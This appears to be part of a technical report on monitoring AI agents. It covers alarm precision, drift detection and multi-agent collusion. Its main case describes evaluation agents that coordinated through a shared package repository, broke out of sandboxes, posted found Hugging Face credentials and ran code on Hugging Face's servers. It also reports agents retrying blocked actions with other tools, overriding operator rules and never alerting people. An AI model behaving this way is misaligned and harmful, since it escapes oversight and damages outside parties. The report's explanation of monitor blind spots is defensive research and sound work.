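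*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about computer security. Its example is a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that recognised every one of those records would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be right. Several published detectors that Axelsson compared with the 1-in-100,000 requirement had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

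Those detectors are long out of date, but the arithmetic still applies, and so does Axelsson's worry about the person who receives the alarms. He had no experiments on security staff, so he drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These studies suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false, and in the example above more than 99% would be false.

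### How common are rogue runs?

The result depends heavily on $p$, the share of runs that are rogue, which nobody knows well. The table applies the same rule and varies only $p$.

| Share of runs that are rogue | True alarms per 100,000 runs | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1.9% | 1,710 | 981 | 64% |

Some evidence supports both ends of this range. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories from its own coding agents over five months, and about 1,000 conversations, or at most about 1 in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of those alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. The last row uses the share of SWE-chat sessions in which researchers found an agent seriously weakening monitoring or review without permission.

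The two figures differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because they count different things. OpenAI's figure counts only alerts above a certain severity, so it leaves out milder cases and anything the monitor missed. A mediocre rule may be good enough for a defender who wants to know about every unapproved settings edit, because those are fairly common, but it would be nearly useless on its own for one who cares only about agents trying to escape control, which is much rarer.

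### Rates per action and rates per run

Published error rates often describe single actions, which makes them look better than they are for a whole run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If a harmless run contains $n$ such calls and each has the same independent chance $a$ of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

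$$f = 1 - (1-a)^n$$

With $a$ at 0.4%, a run of 100 calls has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure is probably lower, because an agent that does one odd-looking thing often does it several times, so false alarms tend to cluster. Anthropic says about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses the same reviewer, include a blocked action. It doesn't say how many of those blocks were correct, but if rogue sessions are rare, most were probably wrong.

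Reaching a false-positive rate of 0.009% per run would be very hard with alarms on single actions. With 100 independent checks per run, each check could falsely flag only about one in 1.1 million harmless actions.

### Requiring two indicators

A company can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when two indicators appear in the same run. Suppose each indicator detects 90% of rogue runs and fires on 1% of harmless ones. Suppose also that they are independent within each group, so that among rogue runs, and likewise among harmless ones, whether one fires doesn't affect how likely the other is to fire. Both then fire in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of rogue runs and in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of harmless runs. In the 100,000-run example, this gives about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is right rises from 0.9% to about 45%. But the company would miss 19% of rogue runs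 instead of 10%.

A third independent indicator of the same quality would raise the probability to nearly 99%. But that figure depends almost entirely on the indicators being independent, and these usually aren't.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up a weekly clean-up of old test databases. The agent starts several processes, edits a settings file and creates a scheduled task. This one authorised job produces three of the four indicators. The second and third add little evidence that the agent is rogue, because they are expected during maintenance.

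How many alarms are false depends on how often the second indicator fires in harmless runs where the first has already fired. The next table shows results for different values of that rate, with detection of rogue runs fixed at 81%.

| Harmless runs with the first indicator that also show the second | False alarms per 100,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 45% |
| 10% | 100 | 7% |
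| 50% | 500 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.8% |

If half of the harmless jobs that trigger the first rule also trigger the second, most of the benefit of adding the second rule disappears. In the last row, the second rule removes no false alarms and still discards some true ones.

Drawing the two indicators from different logs doesn't make them independent. The clean-up job would change the process tree, the file hashes and the list of scheduled tasks, all because of the same request. It is better to compare the run with its written list of permissions first and discard any indicator the request explains. If the developer asked for the clean-up, its scheduled task shouldn't count. An unapproved change to the logging service during the same job should still count, because setting up a clean-up doesn't explain it.

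### What coding agents set off on real machines

Alerts from real machines show that ordinary coding work can trigger several security rules. The week of alerts from June 2026 that Sophos analysed came from its software on customers' Windows computers. Some of its rules block an action, while others only record it silently. Measured by the number of different machines affected, the hits that followed from AI agents' activity broke down as follows:

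| Type of rule | Largest categories of hits |
|---|---|
| Blocking | Credential access 56.2%, execution 28.8% |
| Silent | Evasion 38.5%, command and control 34.0%, execution 11.1% |

Credential access means reading stored passwords and similar secrets, and execution means running programs in suspicious ways. Command and control normally means malware taking orders from an outside server, but Sophos attributes the silent hits here to agents that made network calls, started child processes and wrote commands in a style that attackers also use.

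Much of the credential access had an ordinary explanation. The credential rule that triggered most often detects programs that decrypt secrets saved by a web browser. One common source of these alerts was a popular add-on that lets coding agents control a browser, and Sophos considers the example it examined almost certainly benign. Another rule, more than five years old, was meant to catch attackers who disguise commands with unusual text formatting. Agents happen to format commands in a similar way, so Sophos has tightened the rule to reduce false alarms.

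In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site, and Sophos' software blocked the download tool. The agent tried several variations over about ten minutes, then switched to a second tool, which a different rule blocked. The download was apparently harmless, and the second alarm probably happened only because of the first block. A defender who treated the two alarms as independent evidence would have become much more suspicious for no good reason. Sophos notes that changing tools after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely.

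The Hacker News (2026) summarises the findings as showing that the agents "are not malicious", but Sophos is a little more careful. One agent closed a user's browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored data and listed the passwords saved in Windows. Sophos says this would have been enough to get a security analyst on a call, and doesn't establish that the user had asked for it. The agent was running with its permission checks switched off, so the user may never have seen a permission request.

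These percentages, including the 56.2%, are shares of machines with blocking hits, so they aren't false-positive rates, which are shares of harmless runs. Suppose 562 machines had a credential alert that week. If 10,000 machines had been running harmless agents, about 5.6% of them would have raised one, and if a million had been, about 0.06%. The 56.2% would be the same in both cases. Sophos doesn't report how many machines or runs there were, or how many of the alerts were justified. Its data show which rules agents trigger, and it describes the shift in alerts as "not large yet".

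### No false alarms in 32 runs

Estimating a false-positive rate requires runs known to be harmless, and AgentSpy's security test included some. Bühler and colleagues took five tasks, each with a different attack hidden in a script. They ran each task five times with an instruction to run the script and five times without that instruction. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction.

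| | Runs | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent carried out the attack | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Instruction present, attack not carried out | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| No instruction | 25 | 0 | 25 |

AgentSpy's rules test one system call at a time, so its results are good evidence that single-action rules can work when they cover the right boundaries. All 14 alarms were correct. The rules caught every attempt at four of the attacks and missed all four attempts at the fifth, a backdoor attack that stayed inside the permitted folder and would do harm only later. The overall detection rate of 78% therefore depends on the mix of attacks tested and is a poor guide to the rate for any particular attack.

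The perfect precision comes partly from the design of the test. More than a third of the runs were rogue, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the example above. The 32 harmless runs are also too few to rule out a fairly high false-positive rate. If the true rate is $f$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 32 of them is $(1-f)^{32}$. At a rate of 9%, this comes to

$$0.91^{32} \approx 0.05$$

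A rule that raised false alarms on 9% of harmless runs would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of raising none in this test, so by the usual 95% standard, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 9%. At 9%, the company with 100,000 runs a day would get about 9,000 false alarms and 8 true ones. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.009%, it would need about 33,000 harmless runs with no false alarms.

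Treating the 32 runs as independent is also generous, because they repeated only five tasks. Another part of the study suggests that a wider range of work would cause some alarms. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs produced a correct result. In 8 of them, at least one run had contacted an online service irrelevant to the task, such as a search engine. The researchers didn't apply the security rules to those runs, but the rule against unlisted hosts would probably have fired if the task's list contained only the hosts it needed. Whether such an alarm is false depends on whether the developer minds an unrequested web search.

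### Block, ask or record

A low precision doesn't make an alarm worthless. It may still be sensible to act on an alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100 if the response is cheap and the harm would be large. Let $q$ be the precision, $L$ the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and $C$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is cheaper on average than doing nothing when

$$qL > (1-q)C$$

With 9 true alarms for every 1,000 false ones, this holds when $L$ is more than about 111 times $C$. If a wrong block delays the developer by one minute, blocking is worthwhile whenever the harmful action would take more than about two hours to fix. Deleting a live database easily meets that condition, but starting one extra test process doesn't.

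How much a wrong block disrupts the agent's work depends on what happens next. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent is told why the action was blocked and can look for a safer way to continue, so Anthropic says a false positive usually leads to a single retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and escalates to the user. This limit is needed because an agent may respond to a block by trying the same thing with another tool, as the Codex download shows. Anthropic's harness instructs the agent not to do this, but an instruction alone can't guarantee that the agent will comply.

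If people spent five minutes checking each of the 1,009 daily alarms, the company would need more than ten of them working full time. They might also miss dangerous actions. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

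The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, and the study supports a product decision that Anthropic had an interest in defending. Still, Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission requests, so many of them plausibly no longer read each one. If the company's staff did no better than the testers, they would stop about one of the nine rogue runs that its rule detects each day.

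Asking the user helps most when it's unclear what the user wanted. Auto mode's reviewer let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting its history, and the user could have confirmed that in a few seconds.

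Recording an action without interrupting anyone is the least burdensome response, and it suits actions that are common and easy to reverse. The record can become evidence if something else in the run looks wrong. Recording alone is a poor choice for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting files, because it doesn't undo the damage.

These drawbacks lead to different responses to the four indicators. The table assumes an ordinary coding task whose written list doesn't determine the response.

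| Action | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a helper program during a test | Record | It happens in most runs, and one more process rarely does harm |
| Scheduling a nightly backup | Ask | The user knows whether they want it, and waiting costs little |
| Widening its own permissions | Block, then let the agent ask | A retry is cheap, and the new access could allow much worse actions |
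| Switching off logging | Block and pause the agent | The missing entries may be the ones needed to find out what happened |

Anthropic is stricter about scheduled tasks. Its default rules block an agent from installing cron jobs, disabling logging or changing its own permission settings unless the user has clearly authorised the action. This is reasonable for an agent working unattended, because the user may not answer a question for hours and can set up a blocked backup job in the morning.

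The right response also depends on the machine. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions, despite its evidence that reviewers often approve dangerous commands. The recommendation is consistent with that evidence if people get few enough requests to read each one properly, which means letting software handle most of the routine ones.

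## Why does drift escape checks on single actions?

Blocking, asking and recording all depend on an action triggering a rule, and in some rogue runs no single action would trigger one. A single-action rule checks one action of one agent, so it cannot detect faults that lie in changes over time (drift), in what several agents do together (collusion), or in the relation between an action and the purpose of the task (reward hacking).

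### Two runs, one verdict

Write $r(a) = 1$ if the rule raises an alarm on action $a$, and $r(a) = 0$ if it permits the action. The rule's verdict on a run $R$ with actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is

$$V(R) = \max\big(r(a_1), \dots, r(a_n)\big)$$

$V$ is 0 for any run that contains only actions the rule permits, whether the run is harmless or rogue. The order and frequency of the actions make no difference.

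Snyk describes a fictional indexing agent whose access rights extend beyond its approved collections. Over time, it starts following links to other documents "to improve completeness" and ranking documents by how often people open them. Few people open security advisories, so these drop out of the search results. A rule based on access rights produces the same result in the twentieth week as in the first.

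Checking every read against the written list would solve only half of this problem, because the other half is in how the agent ranks documents. Ranking is part of its job, and a low rank for one advisory may be correct. The fault is that the agent ranks nearly all advisories low. A rule that flags each low ranking would raise alarms in almost every harmless run, and its precision would be close to zero.

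### Four changes that can look alike

| What changes | Example | Where to look for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal during a long run | A coding agent starts editing folders that it avoided at first | The trajectory |
| The agent's memory | It saves a note about a shortcut and follows it in later sessions | Old versions of the memory |
| The model or the prompt | A new model deletes files where the old one asked first | The dates of updates |
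| The task | The developer asks the agent to index another collection | The request |

The operator authorised the change in the last row, so it isn't drift as this report defines it, but it may look like drift on a chart of the agent's actions.

### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put a model in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served one goal at the expense of the other. News articles and emails from investors argued for the opposite goal, but never ordered the model to switch goals.

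No single purchase would be suspicious here, because buying stocks is the agent's job. The researchers therefore measured drift over the whole run. Their score is the fraction of available money that the agent put into the right stocks without pressure, minus the fraction it put there under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. They repeated each comparison with 20 random seeds.

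Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with a plainly worded profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with an emissions goal. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to ignore the other goal completely, significantly reduced drift in every case.

In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64. The agents were worse at selling the shares they had bought in the first phase than at avoiding new purchases of the wrong kind. A rule that checks single actions can't catch a failure to sell, because there is no action to check.

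Arike and colleagues suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Filling the context with text as long as the original history caused much less drift than the history itself. A history of meaningless replies caused more drift as it grew longer. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

### Newer models and inherited drift

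Models from 2025 did much better on the same test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any of the newer models tested. But when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

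Whether an agent inherits drift depends on the setting. In a second simulation, where the agent ordered an emergency room queue, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Still, agents often pass unfinished work to each other, so testing an agent from a fresh start may not predict how it behaves when it continues another agent's record.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks per run under one rule in the system prompt, while comments in the code argued against that rule. They did ten runs in each setting. In one setting, the rule told the agent to save time by relying on an earlier login check, and the comments urged it to check again. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run, while the other two models rarely did.

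GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly drifted towards security and privacy and seldom away from them. A developer might welcome an extra login check, but the agent was still overriding its operator's instruction. A check on the first task alone would have missed most of these breaches. But each breach was easy to recognise, because the researchers' program found it by searching the code for fixed patterns. Once someone has written such a check, a single-action rule can catch this kind of drift as well as any other method.

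Both studies put steady pressure on the agents, so they provide little evidence of how often drift occurs in everyday work. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Its agents built browser games over several hours and around a thousand model calls, and no combination of model and harness drifted away from the game it had to build. Most of their lapses were departures from their plan or breaches of rules about how to work. A defender may care a great deal about such breaches, even if the finished game is exactly what the user wanted.

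### Losing a rule in a summary

An agent may also break a rule because its harness has removed the rule from its context. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces older parts with a short summary, a step called compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of an assistant with a standing instruction never to email anyone outside the company. The assistant at first refuses to email a contract to an outside lawyer. After a compaction that leaves out the instruction, the user asks again and the assistant sends the contract.

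Chen tested seven models on nine tasks like this one. None of them broke the rule with the full conversation in view. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, they broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Chen checked 81 of the compacted runs more closely. The agent broke the rule in none of the 18 runs whose summary kept it, and in 40% of the 63 whose summary had dropped it.

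These rates come from a severe test, because the summaries were very short and every run ended with a request for the forbidden action. The effect was also much larger for a company's own rules (50 percentage points) than for general safety norms (6 points), which models tend to follow without being told. But a defender's written list is largely made up of the company's own rules.

Reinserting the rule after each compaction used about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. A check in the email tool that refuses outside addresses would be safer still, because it doesn't depend on what the model remembers and would keep working even if the model's behaviour drifted.

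### Change through accumulated memory

Memory carries changes from one session to the next. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that writes a health-check script and saves a note on how to run it. Weeks later a user asks for the health check, and the agent follows its note and exposes login credentials. Saving the note and running the script are both ordinary actions.

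To measure this effect, the researchers paused an office agent at regular points in its history and froze its memory so that it could save nothing new. They gave it the same test requests each time and compared its answers with those of an agent without memory. With some memory designs, the share of requests where memory caused a violation rose to between 30% and 50% as the history grew. With a design that kept only recent material, the share often stayed between 10% and 20%. These figures apply to the chosen requests, not to everyday use.

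*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents made worse tool choices in 38% to 83% of cases when their memories were biased, but in only 5% to 12% when their memories were neutral, so a larger memory isn't harmful in itself. Repeating fixed test requests on copies of the memory is therefore a better check than limiting its size. The test results need some interpretation because an agent may reach the same outcome by a different route, so *DriftGuard* (2026) scores a change in the next action separately from a change in the outcome.

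### Change after an update

A new model or prompt can change an agent's behaviour overnight. Here too a defender can give both versions the same requests and count how often they act differently. *RADE* (2026) defines this as

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, refusing or asking a person. If the new version chooses differently on 15 of 500 test requests, $D$ is 3%. Someone then has to read those 15 cases, because some of the changes may be improvements. The measure also misses changes within a type. If both versions approve a file deletion but the new one deletes more files, $D$ doesn't change.

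Sometimes an agent drifts by failing to change its behaviour when its instructions change. Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with an emissions goal partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A monitor that looked only for changes in behaviour would have missed that the agents were ignoring their current instructions.

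### Adding up small deviations

When nobody can define the boundary in advance, a defender can compare an agent's current behaviour with its baseline, the record of its normal behaviour. Suppose the indexing agent normally reads about two files a day outside its approved collections because other documents refer to them, and its operator accepts this. An alarm on every such read would produce about two false alarms a day, while a generous daily limit would miss a lasting rise to four reads a day.

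The cumulative-sum test, which goes back to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page, adds up small deviations from day to day:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - m - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of out-of-scope reads on day $t$, and $m$ is the baseline average. The test ignores an excess of up to $k$ each day, and this allowance is commonly set to half the rise the defender wants to catch. The sum starts at 0, and the test raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The $\max$ keeps the sum from falling below 0, so a run of quiet days does not hide a later rise.

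With $m = 2$, $k = 1$ and $h = 5$, a rise to an average of 4 reads a day might look like this:

| Day after the change | Reads $x_t$ | $x_t - m - k$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 (alarm) |

The test raises an alarm on the sixth day, although no single day's count looks unusual. If harmless counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, the test gives a false alarm about once every 410 days. A rule that raised an alarm at 7 or more reads in one day would give false alarms nearly twice as often and take about nine days on average to detect the same rise.

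Raising $h$ to 10 makes false alarms much rarer but delays this alarm to about the eleventh day. A steady 3 reads a day would never set off the test, because the allowance absorbs the excess. With 1,000 agents, one false alarm per agent every 410 days still adds up to two or three a day.

The test also needs a quantity that reliably changes when the agent drifts. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed cumulative-sum rules on one model and applied them unchanged to two others. The rules detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations in one model and 1 of 18 in the other. A simpler threshold rule on a different measure detected 11 and 16, but raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. File reads are easier to measure than conversation quality, but these results are a good reason to set thresholds separately for each agent and model.

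An alarm doesn't show what caused the drift either. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift may come from the incoming requests, the model, the document search, the tools or the policy on refusals. A defender should therefore check the dates of recent updates before suspecting the agent's goal.

### A baseline that keeps updating

Continually recalculating the baseline from recent records allows for legitimate changes in an agent's behaviour, but it can also hide gradual drift. Suppose the indexing agent's daily out-of-scope reads rise by one each month, and the defender sets $m$ to the average of the previous 30 days. The current count is never more than 1 above that average, so $S_t$ stays at 0. After a year the agent reads 14 out-of-scope files a day, seven times the original number, without triggering an alarm. With $m$ fixed at 2, the alarm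 would have come six days into the second month of the rise.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt studied the same problem in a population of agents in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026). Five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to 10 of the questions changed over time, and the agents had to learn from each other to keep up. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on those 10 questions, the level of guessing.

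The researchers turned the agents' answers into numbers and combined them into a single value for the whole population at each step. They then tracked this value with a control chart, a method from factory quality control. The chart calculates the average and standard deviation over a reference period and raises an alarm when a new value is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from that average.

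The chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned normally when its reference period was fixed. These alarms largely disappeared when the reference period always covered the latest 200 steps, but this moving reference made gradual changes harder to detect. The chart clearly detected when one agent suddenly began giving bad answers. But when an agent changed gradually, the chart's value mostly stayed within the limits while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined.

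A sudden change is also visible only for a limited time. Once the reference window contains only records from after the change, new records are compared with the altered behaviour and the alarm rate returns to its usual level. Helm and colleagues prove this for a change that shifts the average but not the random variation. A cumulative-sum test has the same problem if its baseline also moves, though they suggest that running both tests together may catch more cases.

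They conclude that a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning while an adaptive one can miss slow harm, and they conjecture that no monitor can avoid this trade-off against every adversary. Their proof covers only the charts they studied and assumes that normal values don't drift, which was untrue even in their own simulation. Their main method fits its measurements using data from the whole run, so it would need changes before it could monitor live agents.

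The trade-off is hardest to avoid for a monitor that sees only the agents' answers, as this one does. An operator usually knows more, including which tasks and updates somebody approved. A defender can therefore keep the original baseline alongside the moving one and let a person decide when to replace the original. If the agent is now far from the original baseline but the moving one raised no alarm, someone should find out why. The comparison doesn't help if the agent was already rogue when the defender recorded the original.

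### A new task that looks like drift

Suppose the operator asks the indexing agent to cover a second collection, and nobody updates the list of approved collections. The next day the agent reads 40 files that the monitor counts as out of scope. $S_t$ jumps from 0 to 37 and the alarm goes off immediately, although the agent is doing what the operator asked.

The work an agent receives can change without any new instruction. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from an Enron employee's mailbox, covering January 2000 to August 2001, when the company was heading for collapse. The agent's total violations kept climbing, but so did those of a version with no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. The rise alone therefore didn't show that memory was corrupting the agent, which is why the researchers used fixed test requests in their main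 experiments.

An agent's original plan is also a poor baseline for detecting drift. In *3D GameDev Arena*, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's work that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of large projects, but all of the work still served the goal. Most work outside the agents' plans was approved after the plans were written. *3D GameDev Arena* therefore recommends judging a long run against its current goal.

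That requires a way to tell acceptable adaptation from drift, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that no standard criterion exists. The problem is hardest when the operator lets the agent choose its own intermediate goals. For the indexing agent, a dated request for the second collection shows that the change was acceptable adaptation. The operator can then add the collection to the written list, so that its files no longer count as out of scope. The original baseline of 2 a day still applies to everything else.

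## Why does collusion escape checks on single actions?

A baseline for each agent is also of little help when agents act together, because each can behave normally while the group does something nobody approved. Suppose a company runs two agents. The sales agent may read the confidential price list and send messages to other agents in the company. The press agent may read those messages and post on outside websites, but it can't open the price list. One morning the records show this:

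| Time | Action | On that agent's written list? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The sales agent reads the price list | Yes |
| 10:04 | The sales agent sends the press agent a message | Yes |
| 10:09 | The press agent posts a comment on a trade forum | Yes |

If the sales agent's message contained next month's prices and the press agent's comment repeated them, those prices are now public. A single-action rule still gives both runs a verdict of 0. Reading either run in full may not help much, because the sales agent only wrote to a colleague, and nothing in the press agent's record marks the figures as confidential. A filter on outgoing posts would catch a copied table, but probably not a remark that customers should wait until next month to buy.

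The leak may still be an accident. The sales agent could have mentioned the prices carelessly, and the press agent could have assumed they were public. It is collusion only if the agents worked together toward a goal the company hadn't approved. The company would want to stop the post either way.

### Cooperation, collusion and coincidence

| Kind of joint behaviour | Example | What the records show |
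|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned cooperation | An agent hands part of its job to a sub-agent through the harness | Messages in the official tool |
| Unsanctioned cooperation through an open channel | Agents that should work alone leave each other notes in shared storage | Readable messages in a place nobody checks |
| Hidden communication | Agents exchange ordinary-looking text with a second meaning | Messages that seem harmless |
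| Parallel behaviour | Copies of one model react to the same obstacle in the same way | Similar actions but no messages |

Training models to cooperate in approved ways may also encourage unauthorised cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes some of them generalised from this to using improvised channels. In one training run it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

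Many agents run on the same model, so they can act alike in ways that look like collusion. If 1,000 stuck copies each have a 2% chance of trying the same forbidden website, about 20 will try it without any contact between them. To distinguish this from collusion, a defender has to find out whether one agent had seen another's work before acting.

Wijk and colleagues examined whether the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 copied a small invention from each other or came up with it independently. One agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The earliest clear case of copying the investigators found came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at another's new mailbox and made its own. The agents could also misjudge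 whether others were copying them. The one that founded their main message board thought the others had discovered messaging independently, when they were following its example.

### How isolated agents came to attack Hugging Face together

The July attack grew out of a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent received software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

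The agents did share one service, a package repository from which they installed software. One agent concluded that its task was impossible, noticed traces of other agents in the repository, and left a note there asking for ideas. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed what followed:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, late evening | The first note appears. Within three hours, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
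| 9 July, morning | A second agent takes over much of the coordination |
| 10 July, morning | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posts them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose private data |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, including leading coordinators, for unknown reasons |
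| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this board, and about 700 had joined the attack, most of them to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

The coordinator that took over on 9 July had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so the founder passed it a file of notes. The new coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often delegated parts of the work again. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

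The agents also developed rules for holding, vetoing and owning pieces of work. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. The rules worked less well when another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied.

Some assignments harmed the agents that carried them out. Coordinators recruited agents that were nearly out of budget to try experiments that might crash their runs, since the results could help the other agents. Such a crash looks like an ordinary fault in a single record, but it was easier to notice across the group. Seven agents stopped in the five minutes before one agent warned the others not to run a particular experiment, while no other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stops. The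 investigators didn't confirm that the experiment caused the stops.

A defender can't count on members of such a group to report it. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to join. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

### Which single actions looked ordinary?

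| Action | How it would look to a check on that action alone |
|---|---|
| Installing a package | Ordinary, because the agents were supposed to do this |
| Looking through the repository's contents | Ordinary, or slightly unusual in large amounts |
| Leaving a note in the repository | Close to ordinary, because it needed only the access for installing packages |
| Breaking out of the sandbox | A clear breach |
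| Using a stranger's Hugging Face credentials | A clear breach |
| Running code on Hugging Face's servers | A clear breach |

Single-action rules could therefore have caught part of this case. By 9 July agents were already breaking out of their sandboxes, and good rules could have raised alarms two days before any agent reached Hugging Face's servers. But those rules would have missed the formation of the group, which took place almost entirely through the first three actions in the table.

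Checks on single actions would also have suggested too small a response. The agent that found the stolen credentials had posted them at once, so stopping it for using them would have left hundreds of other agents with the same credentials. That response would make sense for an agent working alone. The founder's notes likewise remained after its run ended.

### How solid is the account?

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators acknowledge that this affected some judgement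 calls in drafting, though they stand by their claims.

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The counts of about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages rest mainly on text searches that anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of 700 attackers and most statements about motives are less certain because they come from the model's own labels. Some transcripts also contain false entries. These problems cast little doubt on the main finding, because OpenAI's report and the surviving messages also support it.

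### Following messages and data between agents

To detect a group of colluding agents, a defender first needs to know which agent did what. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package repository, so a defender couldn't use it to tell which agent had left a note. Names that agents choose for themselves are unreliable. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another on the message board. The agents then began signing important messages, and at least 19 of them published keys for this purpose. A defender can identify agents more reliably by giving every run its own credential and recording the run's model, its task and which agent started it.

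If agents' identities are reliable, the defender can draw a graph of who passed what to whom, with an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever A writes an item that B later reads. Agents that should be isolated should have no arrows between them, so a single arrow justifies an alarm. For a team of agents, the defender compares the arrows with the team's approved structure.

Wijk and colleagues built such a graph after the event. Their model picked out the most important messages each agent wrote and read, then matched writers with readers, which let them follow assignments through several levels of delegation. A live system could draw the arrows without a model if the shared storage correctly recorded which agent made each read and write.

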